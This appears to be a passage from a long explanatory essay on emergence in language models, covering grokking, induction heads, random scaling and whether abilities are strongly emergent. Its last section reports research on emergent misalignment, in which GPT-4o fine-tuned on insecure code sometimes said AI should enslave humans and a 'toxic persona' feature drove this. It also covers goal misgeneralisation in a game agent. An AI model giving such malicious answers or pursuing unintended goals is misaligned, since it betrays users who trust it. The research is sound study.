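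Olsson and colleagues' evidence for large models was mostly correlational, in some cases drawn from only 15 checkpoints. Later work suggests that induction heads are only part of the explanation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), some induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, and function-vector heads come to matter most when a model learns from solved examples. A model can therefore keep an ability while the mechanism behind it changes.

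### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation of an abrupt ability concerns clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again after 113. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the sums it had not seen. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

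Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds *a* and *b*:

1. It converts *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It does the same for *b*.
2. It combines them using the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching rule for sines. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*. Numbers that differ by 113 have the same angle, so the count starts again automatically.
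3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). This is 1 for the correct answer and less for every other.
4. It repeats this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

The last step is necessary because a single value of *k* produces near ties. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998, but with *k* = 35 it gets −0.99, which rules it out.

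Nobody programmed these rules into the network. To check their explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed the contributions of these five values from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. When they instead removed the contributions of the other 95 per cent of possible values, its performance improved slightly. For this task, then, they could derive the ability from the network's parts.

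They also went back through the training run with two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output can use only the five values of *k*. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when its output can't use those values, so it measures how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
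|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises the training sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Begins to fall | Rises | The circular method develops |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The memorised answers disappear |

The test score jumped only after the network had developed the circular method. For thousands of epochs, the memorised solution remained alongside it. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. The circular method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does, so once it worked well, weight decay removed the memorised solution. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never learned to do unseen sums.

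The explanation does not cover every network that learns to add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task. But *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the explanation to multiplication. On a seven-hour clock, every number except 7 itself is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, the product of 2 and 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents. Networks' method for multiplying had seemed much messier only because researchers had analysed it with a mathematical tool suited to addition.

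### Internal signs of a coming ability

The progress measures changed long before the test score did, but nobody could have used them as a warning at the time, because Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to learn which five values of *k* mattered. They also say they could not predict when the test score would jump. Barez and colleagues say the same of nearly all evidence of this kind.

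That evidence now goes beyond arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was still flat. In other experiments, attention heads began to track sentence structure before the model improved on a grammar test. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that on eight tasks, a simple classifier could read the correct answer from a small model's internal activity before the model could produce it. Because the classifier was trained to find the answer, this shows that the information was present, but not that the model could use it.

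Even the sudden improvement that accompanies induction heads can come from several gradual changes inside the model. In small transformers trained to match items with labels, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that the loss fell suddenly as induction circuits formed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, attributes this fall to three sub-circuits that each develop continuously and have to work together. It rejects the idea that the ability depends on one critical head.

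In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used an internal sign to predict an ability before it appeared. He or she trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters. The models learned to copy repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. In each model, a previous-token head formed before the ability did, typically 975 steps earlier, or about 15 per cent of the time it took to learn the ability. The best alarm based on the loss gave only 50 steps of warning.

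A model can form a previous-token head without learning to copy. Howe designed a second language in which information about the previous token was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The alarm went off for all ten. The false alarms stopped when Howe also required copying to improve slightly before the alarm could go off.

Previous-token heads also formed first in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, three families of open models with public checkpoints. At an early checkpoint, OLMo-2 had the previous-token head but could not yet copy at all.

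### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested directly whether missing attention patterns keep an ability from appearing. They used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size.

In their repetition task, the prompt contains a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without the 9. A model has learned the task once it makes 9 the most probable next token. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different times.

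In a run that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the answer, 9, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Later checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7 per cent of the training run. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers cannot explain this jump, because the answer is a single token and its probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

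They then copied attention patterns backwards in time:

1. They took the first checkpoint that solved the task and the one just before it.
2. They gave the later checkpoint the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of one head.
3. They gave the earlier checkpoint the same prompt but replaced that head's pattern with the recorded one.
4. They measured how much more probable the correct token became, and repeated this for every head.
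5. They selected the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced all their patterns at once.

With these patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint performed nearly as well as the later one, so it must already have contained most of what the task required apart from the right attention patterns. No single head's pattern was enough for this. One of the selected heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, as in the induction circuit.

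Baherwani and colleagues got similar results on three other tasks. In one, a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Before the model learned this, one head gave a lot of weight to "John", but afterwards it gave most of its weight to "Mary".

This is strong evidence that attention patterns were the bottleneck for these prompts. It is weaker evidence that a general ability to copy appeared all at once, because each experiment used only one prompt, and the models learned different prompts for the same task at different times. In the largest models, two repetition prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 selected heads, compared with one or two expected by chance.

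### Why some patterns take so long to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues created an artificial task for which they did know it. They call the task a sparse linear map. The input is 16 random bits, and the output is another 16 bits. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, the first output bit might depend on input bits 2, 7 and 11. If these are 1, 0 and 1, that output bit is 0.

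The model has to learn from examples which three input bits matter for each output bit. There are 560 possible sets of three, and finding two of the right bits doesn't help, because without the third the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model with a nearly correct attention pattern may therefore predict no better than one with a useless pattern.

As a one-layer transformer learned this task, its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time it learned another output bit. Baherwani and colleagues examined one drop closely and found that two heads, which had spread their attention almost evenly just before it, concentrated on the right input bits just after it. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

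When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention weights towards the correct pattern, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each output bit depended on eight input bits, the model finished learning in under 1,000 steps with this help, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. The model was slow to learn where to attend, and the remaining computation was easy.

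Longer inputs made the search harder. The model could learn every version of the task with 8 input bits, but almost none within 10,000 steps with 32. Adding more heads helped, perhaps because each head searches for patterns separately. This may be one reason larger models acquire abilities sooner.

But larger models did not always do better. On the linear map, adding layers either made no difference or made performance much worse. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines information from different positions without using attention, learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer. So the point at which an ability appears depends on the network's design as well as its size.

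### When chance looks like a threshold

If learning times vary by chance, some models will have an ability by the end of training and others of the same size will not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by training the same small transformers many times. In one experiment, they used 200 random seeds for each model size, training the models to add numbers with up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers.

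At many sizes, some models generalised well to the longer numbers and others did badly, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models rose gradually.

A researcher who trains one model per size could mistake this for a threshold, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a successful model scores 90 per cent, a failed one scores 0, and the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points from each size to the next. The last three columns show results that three laboratories might get by training one model of each size.

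| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many models | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Laboratory A would report that the ability emerges at size 3, and Laboratory B at size 4. Laboratory C would see it appear, disappear and come back. About 57 per cent of laboratories would see a single jump, as A and B do, although nothing special happens at any size. Training many models of each size would reveal the steady rise.

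The jump in this example is real, since each model either has the ability or lacks it. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that exact-match scoring did not cause their two peaks. The peaks remained when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously.

They also found one real threshold, at three layers, where successful transformers suddenly appeared. This minimum was smaller than the size at which most models succeeded, so someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have overestimated it.

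A model can score low on a test because it has learned the wrong rule. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the main verb or moving the first verb. On test sentences where only moving the main verb was correct, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, while some scored 0 because they consistently moved the first verb. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent because they applied neither rule consistently.

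To test larger models without training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and randomly reset their last attention layer and output layer. They then retrained each model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Du and colleagues had found a threshold. When a tenth of the text came from MMLU, some of the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero and the rest scored 25 per cent or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 25 per cent or better every time.

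The models that scored near zero had failed to answer in the required format, so this split did not mainly reflect knowledge of the exam subjects. Learning the format might also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found. But retraining a damaged model is quite different from training a new one, so the experiment does not show how much chance matters in ordinary pretraining.

Chance matters more for some abilities than for others. In Howe's experiment, the slowest model took only 1.3 times as long to learn copying as the fastest. Barez and colleagues cite research on many Pythia runs in which most abilities appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially.

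### Larger models and broader abilities

Nanda and colleagues explained how a network made for the purpose performs an artificial task. In research published in 2026, Baherwani and colleagues came closer to real language models by intervening in models trained on ordinary text. But their largest model is less than 1/400 the size of GPT-3, and each of their tasks requires a single token. They say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

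Explaining addition in a one-layer network took a lot of manual work, and large models contain many more circuits that may interact. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking apply to large-scale pretraining, which uses far more data and makes fewer passes over it.

Nobody has yet given a comparable explanation of a broad ability in a frontier model, such as GPT-6 Astra's skill at working out the rules of unfamiliar games. Copying has two identifiable steps, so researchers know which heads to look for. They have no similar list of steps for discovering a game's rules. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that people may not know how to break down a complex task until they have solved it.

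Howe's method would also be hard to apply to a frontier model. Most abilities that worry developers have no known internal precursor. Even if researchers found one, they would need to know how often it gives false alarms. Howe could measure this by training models that were unable to learn the ability, but a developer usually trains only one model at the largest scale.

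## Could an ability of a language model be strongly emergent?

An ability of a language model would be strongly emergent only if it could not be deduced, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the model's parts and their arrangement. Nobody has explained how a frontier model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but that does not make the ability strongly emergent. Broad tested for strong emergence by asking what a mathematical archangel could deduce. It is fairly clear that the archangel could deduce anything a language model does, because engineers wrote the rules that the model's parts follow.

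### What the archangel could calculate

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Here is a network of three neurons with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- Neuron 1 outputs *x* + *y*.
- Neuron 2 outputs *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative.
- Neuron 3 takes the output of neuron 1 and subtracts twice the output of neuron 2.

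| *x* | *y* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 (the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network detects whether exactly one of its inputs is 1. No single neuron of this kind could do that, but anyone can deduce from the three formulas that the network does it, without having seen such a network run.

A language model has billions of weights and some more complicated components, such as attention heads, but these also do only arithmetic. GPT-3 does about two operations per parameter for each token, so a person doing one operation per second would need about 11,000 years to calculate a single token. The archangel can do any calculation, which suggests the following argument.

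1. A trained model's weights, its design and the input text determine, by the rules of arithmetic, how probable the model makes each possible next token.
2. Anyone can learn the rules of arithmetic without having come across a language model.
3. The archangel can therefore calculate the probabilities for any input. By adding a token to the input and repeating the calculation, he can find the probability of any longer answer.
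4. A behavioural ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, is a pattern in a model's answers to many inputs.
5. So the archangel can deduce whether a model has the ability.
6. Nobody could deduce a strongly emergent property, even in principle. The behavioural abilities of language models are therefore not strongly emergent.

### Hidden properties, randomness and rounding

Broad described the unpredictability of silver chloride in two ways, which he thought were equivalent in practice. One is that silver has countless "latent" properties, each of which appears only in the presence of a particular element. The other is that no general principle connects the compound's properties with those of silver and chlorine in isolation. Neither description fits an artificial neuron. Its formula gives its output for every possible input, so it has no latent properties, and neurons combine by a single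 principle, with the output of one becoming an input to others.

Randomness is a more obvious difficulty. A model produces only probabilities, and a separate step picks the token, usually at random. Havlík mentions several settings that control how random the choice is, including temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.99 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2 to 0.75 and 0.25.

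The archangel cannot say which token the program will pick unless he knows the random numbers. Computers usually calculate these from a starting number using a fixed formula, so he could do the same if he knew that number. If they came from physical noise, he could still calculate how often the model would answer correctly, and having an ability only requires answering correctly often enough. A program that simulates dice is unpredictable in the same way, and nobody thinks it obeys special laws.

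Rounding causes a smaller problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. It adds 0.004 to 1.00 and gets 1.00, then adds another 0.004 and still gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding this to 1.00 gives 1.01. The chips that run language models do many additions at once, in an order that can vary between runs. When two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

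To predict the exact text, the archangel would need to know how the chip rounds numbers, in what order it adds them, and perhaps the physical details that affect its timing. But these are more facts about the parts and their arrangement. Strong emergence would require something like transistors that do arithmetic correctly in a spreadsheet but incorrectly in a language model. Lloyd Morgan made a similar claim about life when he said that physical events run a different course in its presence. There is no sign of such an effect in computers. People run the same published weights on chips from different manufacturers and get the same probabilities, apart from rounding.

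### Is running a model a deduction or an experiment?

Broad did not allow the archangel to learn about a whole by observing wholes of the same kind. Someone might object that the archangel does exactly this when it runs the model to find out what the model does, much as a chemist finds out about silver chloride by making some.

A chemist who mixes silver and chlorine will see the true result even if her theory of atoms is wrong, whereas an archangel with a pencil and paper will get the right answer only if he applies the rules the model follows. Each line of his calculation follows from the line before, and he needs no fact about how any language model has behaved. He does need the weights, but these are part of the description of how the model is built, and Broad allowed such a description in his example of the clock.

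When a researcher runs a model on a computer, she relies on the machine to do the arithmetic. The answer is the same as it would be with pencil and paper, even if one calls the run an experiment on a physical object. Strong emergence requires that no such calculation exists.

Bedau also treats simulation as a kind of derivation. Many abilities of language models may be weakly emergent in his sense, though it is hard to prove that no shortcut exists. The small network's ability to add on a 113-hour clock probably isn't, because anyone who understands its circular method can see, without running it on new sums, why it will get them right.

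The archangel's task is always finite for a single answer. GPT-3 accepts at most 2,048 tokens at a time from a list of about 50,000, so there are roughly 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible full-length inputs. An agent that could save notes to an unlimited external memory would be more like the Game of Life, because no algorithm could tell in every case whether the agent would ever do some particular thing, even though each of its steps would still follow from the rules.

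### From answers to abilities

A model's weights do not include a definition of "can add". Someone has to decide which answers count as correct and how many the model must get right, and scoring by exact match can give very different results from scoring by edit distance. Choosing a definition does not add a law of nature, and once someone has chosen one, the archangel can apply it.

Some abilities also depend on how people react. The archangel can calculate every sentence a model will write, but to deduce that the model can talk a customer into buying a car, he would also have to predict the customer's reaction. That raises Broad's original question of whether anyone could deduce the behaviour of a living body from its chemistry. Any strong emergence in the conversation would therefore occur in the customer.

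### Deducing what a model will learn

A developer who is deciding whether to train a model has no weights to give the archangel. But training is arithmetic as well. Imagine a model with a single weight, *w*, which starts at 0, and suppose that its error is (*w* − 1)². At each step the training algorithm moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = *w* − 0.25 × 2(*w* − 1)

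The weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875. There is a short-cut here, since after *t* steps *w* is 1 − 1/2ᵗ. Nobody has such a formula for the weights of a language model, so the archangel would have to repeat the whole training run in his head. Whether he could do so depends on what he knows.

| Question | What the archangel knows | Can he deduce the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What will this trained model do? | The weights, the design and the input | Yes, by running it |
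| What will this training run produce? | The starting weights, the training text in order, the algorithm and the rounding | Yes, by repeating the training |
| What will a model of this size learn? | Only the size, the training compute and the general kind of text | Not in general, because the answer depends on details he lacks |

To answer the second question, he would have to be extremely precise. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. Havlík uses this as evidence that networks are highly sensitive systems, like the weather. The experiment is good evidence that predicting a training run exactly is hard, but because the changes were made before training, it does not show that a finished model's answers are equally sensitive.

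The third question is closest to the one that developers face. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with small transformers show that size alone does not determine what a model will learn. But size is only part of the information about a model, and a property is strongly emergent only if it could not be determined even from complete information.

### Havlík's case for irreducibility

Havlík seems to disagree with this conclusion. He calls the abilities of neural networks genuinely emergent and says that nobody can reduce them to the behaviour of individual neurons.

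Much of what he says amounts to weak emergence. He accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, but objects that there is no "analytical way" to get from the neurons to the abilities. In mathematics, an analytical solution is a formula that gives the result directly, so he is saying that there is no shortcut. He also compares networks to cellular automata (such as the Game of Life) and cautiously suggests that Bedau's definition might apply to them.

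Elsewhere he goes further and denies that anyone could, even in principle, deduce a network's ability to generalise from a detailed description of each neuron's activity. He also describes emergent phenomena in general as a new order of existence with special laws of its own. This is close to Alexander's view, and taken literally it is strong emergence.

Havlík's claim seems wrong about behaviour. A description of every neuron's activity includes the activity of the last layer, which fixes the probabilities for the next token. If he means a description that leaves out the connections between neurons, he is right that it would not be enough, but Broad pointed out that describing the parts without their arrangement is not enough for any whole, including a clock.

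Havlík also relies on the fact that neural networks are nonlinear, which means roughly that their outputs are not just weighted sums of their inputs. People cannot work out what a nonlinear network does by adding up separate contributions, but they can still deduce it. Broad, following Russell, noted that even in mechanics the effects of two forces do not add up in the ordinary sense. Speeds of 3 and 4 miles an hour at right angles combine to give 5, which does not contain the 3 and the 4 as parts, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate it. The three-neuron network is also nonlinear, because neuron 2 replaces negative numbers with 0, and the network would not work without that step.

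If nonlinearity were enough to make something emergent, emergence would be everywhere. Hilbert and Sartenaer report that British emergentism had this problem from early on. One of their examples comes from Alexander Bain, who observed in 1870 that tripling a dose of medicine does not make a patient recover three times as fast.

A further argument concerns heat. Havlík notes that philosophers still debate whether physicists can derive the laws of thermodynamics from the motions of molecules, because the usual derivations need additional assumptions. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (Sticker, 2026) discusses the best-known one, Ludwig Boltzmann's assumption that the velocities of two molecules are statistically independent before they collide. Boltzmann wanted to explain why entropy increases in one direction of time. The laws of motion do not imply his assumption, since they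 work equally well in reverse. But calculating a model's output requires no such assumption, because the calculation tracks every number.

Havlík's point is more plausible if it is about explanation. Suppose the archangel works through 350 billion operations and deduces that GPT-3's most probable next token is "7". He has not explained why the model also gets similar questions right. Nanda and colleagues' account of addition on a circle does explain this for one small network, and no list of weights could replace it. Researchers lack such accounts for most abilities, but it does not follow that those abilities obey laws of their own.

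### Compressed descriptions

Krakauer and colleagues also require more than a jump on a graph before they call an ability emergent. The network must contain compressed representations that "screen off" the details beneath them, as pressure does in a fluid. Anyone who knew these representations could predict the network's behaviour without looking at the individual weights.

Krakauer and colleagues consider emergence harder to show for language models than for fluids. The molecules in a fluid are simple and nearly identical, so any complex structure comes from how they interact. The researchers call this "knowledge-out" emergence. They class brains and language models as "knowledge-in" systems, where much of the structure comes from outside and learning adjusts each component individually. An impressive ability may simply reflect the training text. If training has in effect programmed an ability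 into the network, they would hardly call it emergent.

OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that it had formed an internal record of the board, which Krakauer and colleagues count as a possible case of emergence, with two reservations. A later study concluded that the record was a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict moves.

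They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is highly capable, but it cannot connect one of its methods with another or adapt a method to a new purpose. They take intelligence to mean solving many kinds of problem with a few compact ideas, often by analogy, as physicists do when they use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. In 2025 they judged that language models showed emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence remained unproven. Better test scores alone would not persuade them otherwise, because a vast collection of calculators could also score well.

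Krakauer and colleagues do not claim strong emergence. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, whose laws are compatible with the laws of molecules. They come closest to such a claim when they compare humans with monkeys. Both can learn certain associations between symbols by trial and error, and similar patterns of brain activity form in both, but a spoken instruction can produce the pattern in a human within minutes. They conclude that psychological concepts can change a neural network. Broad would have asked whether the archangel could predict the change from the sound waves and the listener's brain, which the experiment does not test.

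*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) turns the requirement into three questions: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether interfering with the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. It reports that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested against this standard. The clock-arithmetic network does well by this standard, since its ability disappeared when Nanda and colleagues removed the components its method uses.

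Krakauer and colleagues call an ability emergent when researchers find the mechanism behind it, whereas Broad would have taken a derivation of the ability from the parts as a reason to stop calling it emergent.

### Information that only the whole carries

A different definition concerns how information is spread among a system's parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what two sources reveal about an outcome into four amounts:

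total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either of two sources, while synergistic information is available only from both together. One proposal is that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the relevant outcome.

The three-neuron network shows how different this is from Broad's idea. Suppose that *x* and *y* are each independently equally likely to be 0 or 1. For someone who knows only *x* or only *y*, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but someone who knows both knows the answer. Together the inputs provide one bit of information about the answer, all of it synergistic. The relation between the inputs and the answer therefore passes the test as well as any relation could, yet it follows completely from three short formulas.

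The measure is still useful for studying language models. Riedl and Rosas describe research on several families of models in which pairs of attention heads in the middle layers carried the most synergistic information, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. Networks with random weights did not have this pattern, so it came from training. Switching off the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than switching off redundant ones.

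The researchers looked only at pairs, because the number of terms grows too fast for larger groups. Riedl and Rosas also acknowledge that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, or which outcome and timescale to consider, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same model.

### The exception for consciousness

The argument about arithmetic covers what a model does, but not whether there is anything it is like to be the model. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that some language model has experiences while it runs. The archangel could calculate every word the model would write about the smell of ammonia but, if Broad was right, could not deduce from the calculation that the model was smelling anything. Many physicalists would reply, as they do about human brains, that this shows only a limit on what the archangel can conceive.

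Whoever is right, the model's abilities stay the same. There are three possibilities:

- The experience is nothing more than the physical activity of the chips, as a physicalist would say. Its effects are then already included in the calculation.
- The experience is something extra but has no effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the epiphenomenalist version of strong emergence.
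- The experience is something extra and does have effects on the model's output. The chips would then depart from the arithmetic, and the calculated answers would sometimes be wrong.

Only the last would affect what a model can do, and there is no evidence that it happens. Strong emergence is easier to defend for human minds, because nobody has checked whether every cell in a working brain follows the laws of physics.

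A well-known difficulty for epiphenomenalism is that if experiences have no effects, it is hard to see how they could be the reason people believe they have them. The same problem arises in practice when a language model writes that it is in pain. The weights and the input fully account for the sentence, and the weights come from training on text in which people describe their pain, so the sentence is poor evidence for or against the model being in pain.

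### Chemistry in 1925 and AI now

Chemists in Broad's time knew which elements a compound contained but had to make it to find out its properties. Similarly, but for different reasons, AI developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, even though they know exactly how they built it.

| | Chemistry in 1925 | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the parts | Chemists inferred the structure of atoms from samples large enough to see | Developers can read every weight |
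| Laws of the parts | Physicists knew some of them | Engineers wrote all of them |
| How the parts combine | Broad knew of no general law | The output of each layer feeds into later ones |
| Variety among the parts | One silver atom behaves much like another | Training sets each weight individually |
| Finding out what a new whole does | Make it and test it | Train it and test it |

Chemists in 1925 lacked the knowledge of microscopic structure and the mathematics that Broad had mentioned, and they also lacked the basic theory. AI developers know the structure and the rules completely, so their difficulty is entirely mathematical.

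This makes AI more like chemistry after 1927, when physicists had the right equation but could not solve it for most molecules. Chemists can rarely calculate exactly what a molecule will do, but concepts such as acids and chemical bonds let them make a good guess. AI researchers, however, have few concepts that would let them guess what a model will do on a given input, although they can calculate it exactly by running the model.

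A complete theory of the parts does not automatically supply such concepts. Sticker points out that chemists have four ways of identifying the bonds in a molecule, which can give incompatible descriptions of the same quantum state, and that quantum mechanics gives no reason to prefer any of them. He also complains that philosophers have no clear criterion for telling weak emergence from strong. Deducibility works reasonably well as a criterion for computer programs, but his point about bonds probably applies to language models too, since researchers who know every weight still have to decide what to count as a circuit.

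The case against strong emergence in language models would hold even if Broad had been right about silver chloride, because computers, unlike atoms, were designed to follow arithmetic. The history is an example of experts mistaking something they could not yet explain for something that might be unexplainable in principle. Broad, a careful philosopher, thought that chemistry offered the most plausible case of emergence only two years before Heitler and London calculated the bond in hydrogen.

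One example cannot support much more than that. Chemistry is the famous case because the deduction succeeded, and no similar deduction has refuted Broad's argument about smell, from the same book. The reason for the movement's decline is also disputed. If Hilbert and Sartenaer are right that philosophical criticism ended it, then only the calculations, and not the decline, are evidence about chemistry.

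The success of quantum chemistry also doesn't make it likely that every ability of a language model has a simple explanation. Heitler and London could explain a bond in a few lines because all electrons obey the same simple laws. A model that has learned from trillions of words may do some things using thousands of unrelated rules of thumb, as OthelloGPT perhaps does. The archangel could deduce what such a model would do, but he might have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself.

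## Do AI systems develop goals by emergence?

A model's tendencies, like its abilities, are patterns in its answers, so the archangel could deduce them in the same way. Researchers who write about emergent goals or values rarely deny this. They mean that a model has acquired a stable tendency towards an outcome that nobody specified.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. Nobody had asked for this, but it is easy to explain, because running right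 and reaching the coin had always gone together in training.

### Broad on systems that seem to have a purpose

Broad needed a way to describe purposeful organisation without assuming what had caused it. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, he calls a system "teleological" if it meets two conditions:

- What people know about it at first glance suggests that an intelligent being built it for some purpose.
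- When they use this idea to guide a closer investigation, they keep discovering parts and relations that fit it.

The second condition is there because one can suppose that anything was designed to do what it does. One could say that a stone's purpose is to lie where it is, but this would not help anyone predict what the stone will do next or what is inside it.

For Broad, a system is teleological if it looks as if someone designed it for a purpose, whether or not anyone did. He also thinks a finished system can be both teleological and mechanistic. A watch is teleological, yet its behaviour follows entirely from its parts, their arrangement and general laws. Evidence that an AI system has a goal is therefore not evidence of strong emergence.

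People design AI systems, so the interesting cases are those in which a system behaves as if built for a purpose its developers did not choose. Broad's second condition then requires that the supposed purpose correctly predict the system's further behavior. The hypothesis that the game agent was pursuing the coin fitted everything it did in training but failed when the coin was moved.

### Emergent misalignment

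In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. Fine-tuning is a short additional round of training on chosen data. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team had selected, while the original model never did. The team called this emergent misalignment.

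The malicious answers seem to have depended on the assistant in the original examples harming people who trusted it. When the users in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model gave almost no malicious answers, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on other kinds of harmful data and after reinforcement learning. It also occurred in models that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain it.

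To find the cause, they compared models before and after fine-tuning:

1. They recorded the internal activity of both versions of a model.
2. They broke this activity down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each state of the model using only a few features out of a long list. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.
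3. They looked for features that had become more active.
4. They strengthened or weakened these features artificially, which is called steering, and watched how the answers changed.

One feature, called the "toxic persona", controlled the malicious answers most strongly and was active in every misaligned model examined. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that models learn from text how different types of people behave, including careless or misleading ones. On this account, fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens the model's representation of a bad character, because that makes the harmful answers more probable. This representation then affects the model's answers on every other subject.

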